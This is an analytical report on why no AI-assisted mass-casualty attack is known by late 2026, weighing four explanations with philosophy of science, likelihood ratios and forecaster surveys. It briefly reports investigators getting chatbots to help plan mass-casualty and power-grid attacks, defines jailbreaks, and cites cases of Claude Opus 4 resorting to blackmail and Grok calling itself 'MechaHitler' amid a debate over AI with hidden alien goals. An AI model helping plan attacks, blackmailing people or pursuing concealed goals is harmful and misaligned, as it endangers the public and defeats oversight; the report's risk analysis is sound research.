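# Which explanations for the absence of AI misuse catastrophes can be tested

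## The missing AI misuse catastrophe and four explanations for it

A misuse catastrophe is mass death, or damage on a comparable scale, that people cause on purpose with material help from AI. Where an argument needs a number, this report uses a threshold of more than 100,000 deaths. Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have warned that capable models could help people cause a catastrophe they could never have managed alone, especially with a biological weapon. As of early December 2026, there is no known case. The four competing explanations are that AI does not remove the main practical obstacles, that very few people want to attack this way, that safeguards stopped the attacks, and that the attacks are still to come.

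### The attack that people feared

In the usual scenario, a person or small group with little scientific training wants to kill a great many people. They ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude how to obtain, grow and release a dangerous pathogen, and it coaches them through the steps where an amateur would normally fail. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) made an early version of this argument, saying that turning a pathogen into a terror weapon used to take many PhDs, but that genetic engineering combined with AI had sharply cut the skill, money and time required.

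Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, restated the fear in "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay of January 2026. He argued that few people have both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the expertise to do it, and that AI could supply the expertise to those who have only the wish. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a survey of the debate from early 2026, quotes his phrase for them, "malicious (but otherwise average) people". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

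No modern terrorist attack has come near the feared scale of 100,000 deaths. The 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern American history, killed five people, and 100,000 is 20,000 times that number. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Catastrophes on the feared scale were therefore already absent before chatbots existed, and the question is why AI has not changed that.

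### What had happened by December 2026

On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave an annual update on threats to the country. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, Khanna reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reported McCallum's warning about AI and bioweapons, along with a remark that AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. But the outcome McCallum feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

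Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and reported in July 2026 that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had come to train them in person. None of this work involved biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Other evidence comes from tests, in which nobody intends harm. US federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got four leading chatbots (Grok, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT) to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid, as Meyer reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (November 2026). This is evidence of what the chatbots will do when asked, but not of whether a real attacker with the same answers would have succeeded.

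Even if there is no known case of AI misuse, there may be unknown ones. A plot that failed in somebody's garage may leave no public trace, and a police file may never mention that the suspect used a chatbot. A catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would be hard to miss, although investigators might take a long time to establish that somebody had caused it deliberately, or that AI had helped.

### Uplift, thresholds, safeguards and open weights

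Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives an attacker little uplift if the textbook is easy to find online. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness nonprofit, told Transformer that getting all the information assembled on request is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

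Researchers can measure uplift by experiment. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks, some with a leading chatbot from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Many participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By contrast, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

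A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which the people who set it think a risk becomes serious. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes three for biology. An AI system might help to identify pathogens that could cause an epidemic. It might act as a "lab coach" that teaches the skills needed to synthesise viruses and troubleshoots failed experiments. Or it might act as an "ops coach" that helps to plan the operation and avoid the police.

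Companies attach stronger protections to such thresholds, and they often apply them before they know that a model has reached one. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the models provide such help. When Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it used the protections of "AI Safety Level 3", the third step on its scale of risk. It also admitted that it did not know how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world.

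Safeguards are protections in AI models or around them. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, block suspicious answers, monitor how customers use the service and close accounts. Other safeguards don't involve AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In early 2026 no American law required these checks, and EconoTimes describes the British guidance as voluntary.

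Most of a developer's safeguards fail for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see what users do with such a model or stop them from removing its refusals, and no one can recall the files. Many specialised programs that predict or design proteins and genetic sequences are already public in this way.

### Four explanations

In *Why Aren't Things Worse?*, the computer security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) asks why more bad things don't happen. He is thinking mainly of cybercrime, and suggests that lack of skill, the difficulty of running an operation, and moral restraint may limit it. The explanations for the absence of an AI misuse catastrophe are similar to his and add two possibilities, deliberate protection and the passage of time.

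The obstacle explanation is that no catastrophe has happened because AI does not remove the main practical barriers, such as laboratory skill, materials and delivery. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reached roughly this view after interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera grants that chatbots make some steps easier, such as deciphering research papers or planning purchases, but finds that AI has not much changed the calculation for someone who wants to do harm. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argues in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that an attacker has to obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it, all without anyone noticing. But Barak adds that missing information may be a larger part of the difficulty for biological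 weapons than for any other weapon of mass destruction, which would weaken the obstacle explanation for biological weapons.

According to the low-demand explanation, very few people want to cause a catastrophe by these means, so the barriers matter less. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism." American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology likewise concluded that having the skill does not imply wanting to use it. Even people who want to kill have reasons to choose other weapons. Olvera points out that nobody can aim a virus or time its spread, and that a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable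 for almost any real goal.

The safeguard explanation is that protections in or around AI models stopped a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Anthropic comes closest to holding this view. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support bioweapons development, though it did not claim that they intended harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Showing that blocking a user prevented a catastrophe would require establishing what that user would have done without the safeguard.

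Amodei is the clearest proponent of the not-yet explanation. Amodei writes that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". One version of the explanation is that AI is still not capable enough. This fits OpenAI's description of its model GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The other version is that the models are already good enough, but attackers have not had time to use them. Michael Montague, one of the experts whose estimates Olvera reports, assumes that building a virus in secret would take several hundred days of laboratory work. On that assumption, an attacker who began with a model released in early 2026 might well still be working on the virus.

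### How the explanations combine

More than one of these four explanations can be true. We can see this roughly by writing the expected number of catastrophes as a product, N × p × s × t, where N is the number of people who would try, p is the chance per year that any given one of them gets past the practical obstacles with AI's help, s is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop, and t is the number of years capable models have been available.

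Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people would try to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance per year of succeeding without safeguards, and that safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. Over two years, the expected number of catastrophes is 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.4, so the most likely result is none. The expected number would rise to four if ten times as many people wanted to try, if their odds in the laboratory were ten times better, if there were no safeguards, or if twenty years had passed instead of two. All four explanations are partly true in this example, and the absence of a catastrophe is not enough to tell which factor contributed most.

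The factors also affect one another, and multiplying them obscures this. If people avoid bioweapons partly because they are so hard to make, an AI system that made the work easy might also increase demand. One person can hold several of these views together. Manheim, for example, stresses how few people want to commit terrorism, and he also finds it "very, very worrying" that he does not know how far away custom-made pathogens are.

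### Why the choice matters for policy

A government that accepts the obstacle explanation can worry less about chatbots and concentrate on laboratories, materials and DNA orders. Manheim and Batalis already think most of the useful work on biological risk lies outside AI. If the reason is low demand, governments should watch who is seeking such weapons and whether their number is growing. Olvera notes that the number could grow if large economic shifts leave more people disgruntled. Officials who credit the safeguards should keep them, and should worry a good deal about open-weight models that are as capable as the safeguarded ones.

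People who accept the not-yet explanation have reason to prepare. Barak expects that nobody can block access to dangerous information forever, because open models keep improving. He treats restrictions on chatbots as a way to "buy time" for early detection of outbreaks, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment. These three defenses would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if an attack never came.

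Other mistakes do more harm. If a government drops its safeguards because it believes that practical obstacles prevent a catastrophe, when the safeguards were preventing it, the government may learn of the error only from the catastrophe itself. The opposite mistake, keeping needless restrictions, is harder to notice. The abilities that alarm security services also help scientists develop drugs and vaccines, so these restrictions slow that research year after year. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

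Waiting makes sense only if the data will eventually distinguish between the explanations. Another year without a catastrophe would fit all four as they are now stated, and even an attack might not change the minds of some people who hold them. Which of the four could be shown wrong by something people are likely to observe?

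## What it means for an explanation to be effectively unfalsifiable

An explanation is effectively unfalsifiable if, as stated, it is compatible with every observation anyone is likely to make in the period that matters. For AI misuse, that period is roughly the next few years, when governments and companies have to decide what to restrict. Philosophers usually start from a stricter definition, under which a claim is unfalsifiable only if no conceivable observation could refute it. Hardly any claim about AI misuse meets that definition, because a complete record of every attempted plot, including the plotters' chat logs, would settle most of the argument. In practice, nobody will have such a record.

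### What a theory forbids

The philosopher of science Karl Popper began to worry about testability as a student in Vienna in 1919. His friends admired the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler because the theories seemed to explain everything. Popper (1957) recalled in *Science* that this bothered him. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the first man's act to repression and the second's to sublimation. An Adlerian could attribute both to feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to fit.

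By contrast, Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found this shift in 1919. If the shift had definitely been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that every good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that agreement with the facts supports a theory only if the prediction was risky. He also wanted scientists to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

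Similar-sounding claims about AI misuse can differ greatly in how easily they can be falsified. A single amateur who made a pandemic pathogen with a chatbot's help would refute the claim that no amateur can. But ten years without an attack would not refute the claim that somebody will do it sooner or later, because the attack could still come after that. Adding a deadline would make the second claim falsifiable.

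Many claims in this debate are about probabilities, however, so no observation can strictly rule them out. If very few people want to cause a catastrophe, a cluster of serious plots next year would be surprising but not impossible. Popper allowed that some theories are more testable than others, and we need a way to measure how testable probabilistic claims are.

### Blaming another assumption

Even a definite prediction can fail without refuting the hypothesis behind it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed that physicists can't derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

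Duhem's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells, was an experiment by Léon Foucault. The particle theory of light predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, while the wave theory predicted that it would travel slower. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory, but Duhem argued that it refuted only the particular system that Newton and his successors had built, and that physicists could have built another particle theory to fit the result. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, if necessary by deciding that they are hallucinating. Quine thought that logic permits such a response, but he did not think it was usually sensible.

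The same thing happens with evidence about AI. Someone who holds the obstacle explanation might predict that novices with a chatbot will do no better in a laboratory than novices with the internet. That prediction relies on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the tasks resemble the hard parts of making a weapon and that volunteers try as hard as terrorists would. Active Site's trial matched the prediction. If a trial with a newer model finds a large difference, supporters of the obstacle explanation can answer that the trial left out obtaining materials and releasing the pathogen. People who favour the not-yet explanation could answer the first trial just as easily, by saying that it used a chatbot from mid-2025.

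When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in another assumption behind the prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they likewise proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's.

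### Repairs that come too late

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, tried to say when such repairs are acceptable. He pointed out that scientists do not drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. They have a "hard core" of claims that they refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. He judged these changes by whether they lead to new predictions that come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return 72 years later, and it did.

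Lakatos used Marxism as an example of a failing research programme. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrially developed society. When it occurred in Russia instead, they explained this with auxiliary assumptions that, according to Lakatos, were "all cooked up after the event". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), each new version of a healthier programme predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and some of these predictions turn out to be true.

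After a bad trial result, a defender of the obstacle explanation could meet the first condition by making a new prediction that could easily be wrong. For example, someone who says that the real barrier is releasing the pathogen could predict that future police files will show plotters getting through the laboratory work and then failing at release. Saying only that the trial was unrealistic would not meet the condition, because it predicts nothing.

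Lakatos thought a scientist could stick with a failing theory and try to improve it without being dishonest, and that a new research programme might need decades to get going. This is reasonable advice for a physicist but less useful to a government that has to decide this year whether to require checks on DNA orders.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

Deborah Mayo's minimal rule is that we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it could be false. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, sets out this rule in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She calls a check that a claim was practically guaranteed to pass "bad evidence, no test".

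One of her cases is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for treatment that a statistical model was supposed to choose for each of them. A student had complained that the model's developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best, which made it look accurate. When two outside researchers kept the test data separate from the data used to build the model, it predicted no better than chance. One of the developers dismissed their result, saying they had not used his method.

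Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires both that the data agree with the hypothesis and that it be highly probable that the hypothesis would not have passed so well if it were false. Suppose a company credits its safeguards for a year without a catastrophe. If no capable attacker tried to cause one, the year would have been the same with worthless safeguards, so the safeguards have passed no real test, though a long run of such years may be stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose instead that a skilled outside team spends months trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fails. The team would probably have succeeded if the safeguards were worthless, so this is a fairly severe test of whether the safeguards block such instructions, but not of whether they have prevented a catastrophe.

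A claim can be probable even if it has been poorly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle very likely existed well before they properly tested the idea around 2012. Likewise, a person can consistently think that the obstacle explanation is probably right and that nobody has yet tested it severely.

### Three ways to escape refutation

Some claims cannot be tested even in principle. René Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon that deceives us about everything. Our experiences would be the same whether the demon or a real world caused them, so no instrument, however good, could help us find out which did. The four explanations for the absence of a catastrophe can be tested in principle, because each is about what attackers did or failed to do, and people's actions can leave traces.

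Other claims are testable, but not with the evidence people can get at the time. In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus published his theory that the earth goes round the sun. If he was right, the nearest stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones as the earth moves. Astronomers looked for this shift but did not see it until 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments. By then they had already accepted the theory on other grounds. So when one kind of evidence is unavailable, a claim may still be testable with another, and it is worth looking for it. The safeguard explanation has a harder problem, because its missing evidence concerns what blocked users would have done, which better instruments would not reveal.

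People who hold a testable claim can also protect it by revising it. Popper and Lakatos both found this in Marxism. Its early predictions were bold and checkable, but when several failed, its followers reinterpreted the theory or the evidence each time. The remedy in this case is to get people to say in advance what would change their minds. Lakatos liked to ask Marxists which event would make them abandon Marxism. But he admitted that some followers of Newton would have been just as baffled by the equivalent question, so being unable to answer doesn't prove bad faith.

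### The likelihood-ratio test

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not help choose between them. As a working test, any of the four explanations is effectively unfalsifiable against a rival if every likely observation has a likelihood ratio near 1, or if its proponents will not state the probabilities.

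The numbers in this example are invented. Before the next laboratory trial, a supporter of the obstacle explanation gives a 10% chance that the chatbot will help novices a great deal, and a supporter of the not-yet explanation gives a 40% chance. An onlooker considers only these two explanations and starts out thinking them equally likely. The top half of the table shows how the result should change the onlooker's view. In the bottom half, the supporter of the obstacle explanation has decided that such trials leave out the hardest steps, and so raises the chance of a large benefit to 35%.

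| Result of the trial | Probability if obstacle explanation is true | Probability if not-yet explanation is true | Ratio, not-yet to obstacle | Onlooker's new probability for not-yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 80% |
| No large benefit | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Large benefit (trial discounted) | 35% | 40% | 1.14 | 53% |
| No large benefit (trial discounted) | 65% | 60% | 0.92 | 48% |

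Discounting the trial is reasonable, but anyone who would dismiss a large benefit can't claim much support from a trial that finds none. People who fully accept a finding of no benefit but discount a finding of a large one are using the top half of the table for one result and the bottom half for the other.

No sharp line separates a ratio near 1 from a useful one. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1.1 raises the onlooker's probability to 52%, and a ratio of 3 raises it to 75%. Weak evidence can also add up. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 2.6. The test therefore has to consider together all the observations likely to arrive in the period.

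Mayo criticizes relying on likelihood ratios alone, and two of her objections matter here. First, someone can always invent a rival explanation after the event that fits perfectly, namely that things had to turn out exactly as they did. Second, the ratio is the same whether they thought of this rival before or after seeing the data. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether this should matter. Noah van Dongen and two colleagues, whom Mayo is answering, accept that on their approach the strength of the evidence does not depend on how severe the test was. For the four explanations, it seems safest to require the probabilities before the observation, so the working test counts a refusal to give them as a failure. Mayo warns that even stating a hypothesis in advance does not rule out bias, since people still select and interpret the data.

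Her other objection is that the better of two explanations may still be a bad one. If one claim is that 90% of swans are white and the other is that all swans are black, a single white swan refutes the second and makes the likelihood ratio infinite, yet the true share of white swans could be 30%. Similarly, a test between two of the four explanations provides little evidence about the other two. A trial might support the obstacle explanation over the not-yet explanation even if the real reason there have been no catastrophes is that hardly anyone wants to attack.

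### The dispute over "unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The charge that worries about AI are unfalsifiable is best known from an argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but the same logic applies to people misusing AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by remarking that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

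They argue that a theory about how training works should predict something about the systems that already exist, and that a theory that doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theory was compatible with this all along. In their view, it makes no difference whether the two men are reinterpreting old claims or made claims too vague to fail. I don't quite agree, because the two problems have different remedies. Adding numbers would make a vague claim testable, while a dated record of the original claim would show whether it had been reinterpreted.

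Part of the essay is hard to reconcile with its title. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would most naturally predict that users would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but that the millions of people who use these systems every day rarely if ever do. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it does. They say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. In terms of the working test, their claim is that friendly talk is almost as probable from an AI with alien goals as from a kind one, so the ratio is near 1.

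Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. That is right for coworkers because we know from long experience that they rarely poison each other, but we have no such experience with AI far more capable than people. The example doesn't settle how likely alien goals were to begin with, which is the main disagreement between the two sides.

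A common reply to the charge is that an untestable claim may still be true. Popper agreed, writing that pseudo-science may happen to stumble on the truth, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. If nothing we are likely to observe bears on whether a claim is true, the same holds for its denial, so the claim's being untestable is no reason to believe the denial. A reader commenting on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. In that case we should expect a lack of early evidence, but that lack would not show that the danger is real.

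Confidence is a better target for suspicion. If every observation so far has had a likelihood ratio near 1, a person who is 95% sure of disaster today must have been about 95% sure before seeing any of them. That certainty has to come entirely from the argument, so the argument needs to be very good. Barnett and colleagues make much the same objection when they criticize an extreme thesis that rests on weak evidence. The objection would apply much less to someone who put the risk at 10% based on the same argument, but just as much to someone who put it at 0.01%.

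### Reassuring claims face the same charge

Barnett and colleagues have a reassuring theory that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the main difficulty comes after AI becomes able to kill us. They can accept that weaker models become easier to control, so this observation is barely evidence for one theory over the other.

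Misbehaviour does not separate alien drives from human ones well either. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and distinctly human. Perhaps it is, but people have done nearly every bad thing that a chatbot could do, so "human drives" will fit almost any case unless somebody says beforehand what alien misbehaviour would look like. To their credit, Barnett and colleagues indicate that AI systems regularly plotting to kill everyone would count against their view.

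The claim that AI misuse will never cause a catastrophe is easier to test in principle than the warning that it eventually will, because a catastrophe would refute the claim, while the warning could still be true after any number of years without one. But this test has little practical use, because a government cannot wait for 100,000 deaths to find out whether it should have prevented them, and people who find the claim reassuring do not expect a catastrophe anyway. Useful tests are those that could produce evidence against the claim before a catastrophe happens.

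Misuse probably produces more evidence short of a catastrophe than misalignment does, because would-be attackers can fail, get caught and leave records. If police arrest a man who tried and failed to grow a pathogen with a chatbot's advice, someone who thinks the laboratory work is too hard will take the arrest as confirmation, and someone who expects a catastrophe will take it as a warning. Both can count every such arrest in their own favour unless they have written down what they expect. If the first had predicted one or two such plots by the end of 2028, all failing at an early step, and the second had predicted ten, with several getting most of the way, the arrests would start to show whose view was more accurate.

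## What years without an attack can show

A year without an attack counts against a warning only to the extent that the warning implied an attack was likely that year. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses probability theory to correct the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If an attack would raise someone's confidence in a view, the lack of one has to lower it, because their current confidence is a weighted average of what it would be in each case. But the drop may be very small. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that a creature never lived, and misuse catastrophes may also be rare.

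### What a count of zero rules out

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of one catastrophe every ten years, the chance of three years without one is e^(−0.3), or 74%.

The chance of seeing no attacks in n years, e^(−λn), falls to 5% when λn ≈ 3, so n years without an attack rule out annual rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", which medical researchers often use. If 1,500 patients take a new painkiller and none has a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500.

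Three years without a catastrophe, such as 2023 to 2025, give an upper limit of one catastrophe a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 63%, far more than the forecasters discussed below expect. If 2026 is also quiet, the limit falls to 0.75 a year. Lowering it to 1.5% a year would take 200 quiet years, and 0.3% would take 1,000. Starting the count in 1945 gives a limit of just under 4% a year, but nearly all of those years came before chatbots.

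The limit is not an estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

The rule also assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful when AI models improve every few months. Suppose the rate was 0.3% a year in 2023 and doubles every year. The chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe would still be about 96%, compared with 99% if the rate stayed at 0.3%. But by 2030, the rate that doubles would reach 38% a year.

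### What forecasters expected

How much we can learn from a year without an attack therefore depends on how high the competing estimates are. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

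The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. The researchers then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

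The surveyed experts also estimated how much protections would lower the risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With two protective measures, it fell to 0.4%, almost back to the baseline. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them closed and guard them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

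Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a couple of months after the survey closed. TIME reported in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, but the experts had given the 1.5% figure in answer to a hypothetical question, and the institute had not yet asked them whether they stood by it.

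There is some reason to doubt that they would. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028 after o3 had passed the test, and the median was again 0.3%. The samples differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so this does not show that anyone abandoned an earlier forecast. But it does make 1.5% a poor summary of what forecasters believed once AI had passed the test.

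Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so the risk of a deliberate attack should be lower than their figure. Luca Righetti's estimate for GovAI covers only deliberate attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, but it counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti puts the yearly chance at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the two sets of numbers are not fully independent.

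### How slowly quiet years separate the forecasts

Suppose the 0.3% and the 1.5% are rival estimates of today's annual risk. A year without an attack has a probability of 0.997 under the lower estimate and 0.985 under the higher one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.988. Someone who started at even odds would give the higher estimate a probability of 49.7% after one such year and 47% after ten. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower estimate would take about 190 such years.

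A catastrophe would be much more informative than a quiet year. It is five times as likely on the higher estimate, so a single one would raise the same onlooker's confidence in that estimate from 50% to 83%. Undoing that shift would take about 133 quiet years. Someone who holds the higher estimate should expect to lose a little confidence almost every year, but should not treat a single quiet year as a refutation.

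The other pairs of estimates are no easier to tell apart. Each ratio in the table is the probability of a year without an attack under the higher estimate divided by its probability under the lower one.

| Lower yearly risk | Higher yearly risk | Ratio for one quiet year | Quiet years for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (experts' baseline) | 1.5% (AI matches top virologists) | 0.988 | 190 |
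| 0.4% (AI helps novices, with safeguards and DNA screening) | 1.25% (AI helps novices, with neither) | 0.991 | 270 |
| 0.15% (GovAI, baseline) | 1.0% (GovAI, AI coaches attackers) | 0.991 | 270 |
| 0.005% (a low forecast in the later survey) | 1% (a high forecast in the later survey) | 0.990 | 230 |

The last row compares the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 77 forecasters' estimates. The 75th percentile is 200 times the 25th, yet two centuries without a catastrophe would shift the odds between them by slightly less than tenfold.

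Years without an attack are stronger evidence against a forecast that gave an attack a higher probability. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack in that time. If a sceptic had put the five-year risk at 5%, the ratio of the commission's probability of no attack to the sceptic's would be at most 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, so the five years roughly halved the odds on the commission's view. The effect is modest because "more likely than not" can still allow a nearly 50% chance of no attack.

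The commission's forecast was also conditional. *Preventing an attack* (Physics Today, 2009) reported that the attack was likely "unless concerted and urgent international actions are taken", so a defender could credit the absence of an attack to whatever governments did next. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that the commission never explained in over 100 pages how it had reached its figure. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell which of the commission's assumptions the five years without an attack should have changed.

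### Events frequent enough to count

Suppose instead that one person expects the police to uncover four AI-assisted plots a year and another expects one. The probability of a year in which they uncover none is e^(−4), or 1.8%, on the first view and e^(−1), or 37%, on the second. The first probability is about 0.05 times the second, so an onlooker who initially thought the two views equally likely would give the first about a 5% chance after one such year. It would take nearly 250 years without a catastrophe to reduce confidence in the 1.5% forecast by as much.

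The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether anyone could predict catastrophic terrorism. JASON answered in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody can validate a model of events that have never happened, and suggested studying smaller ones. Before a catastrophic attack, people have to acquire the intent, the ability and the opportunity, and these steps are more likely than the attack itself. If a model predicts common events and relates their frequency to that of large ones, researchers can at least check its predictions about the common events.

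Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from how often smaller ones do, because earthquakes of magnitude 8 are about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 7. Deaths from terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006 also follow a fairly regular curve. JASON used it to estimate the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 at about 7% per decade. Extending the curve to 100,000 deaths would give a yearly risk far below the experts' 0.3%. But JASON warned that such a curve may badly underestimate the risk of a kind of attack that has never happened, such as one with a terrorist nuclear weapon. An engineered epidemic is another example, since a pathogen can keep spreading after its release.

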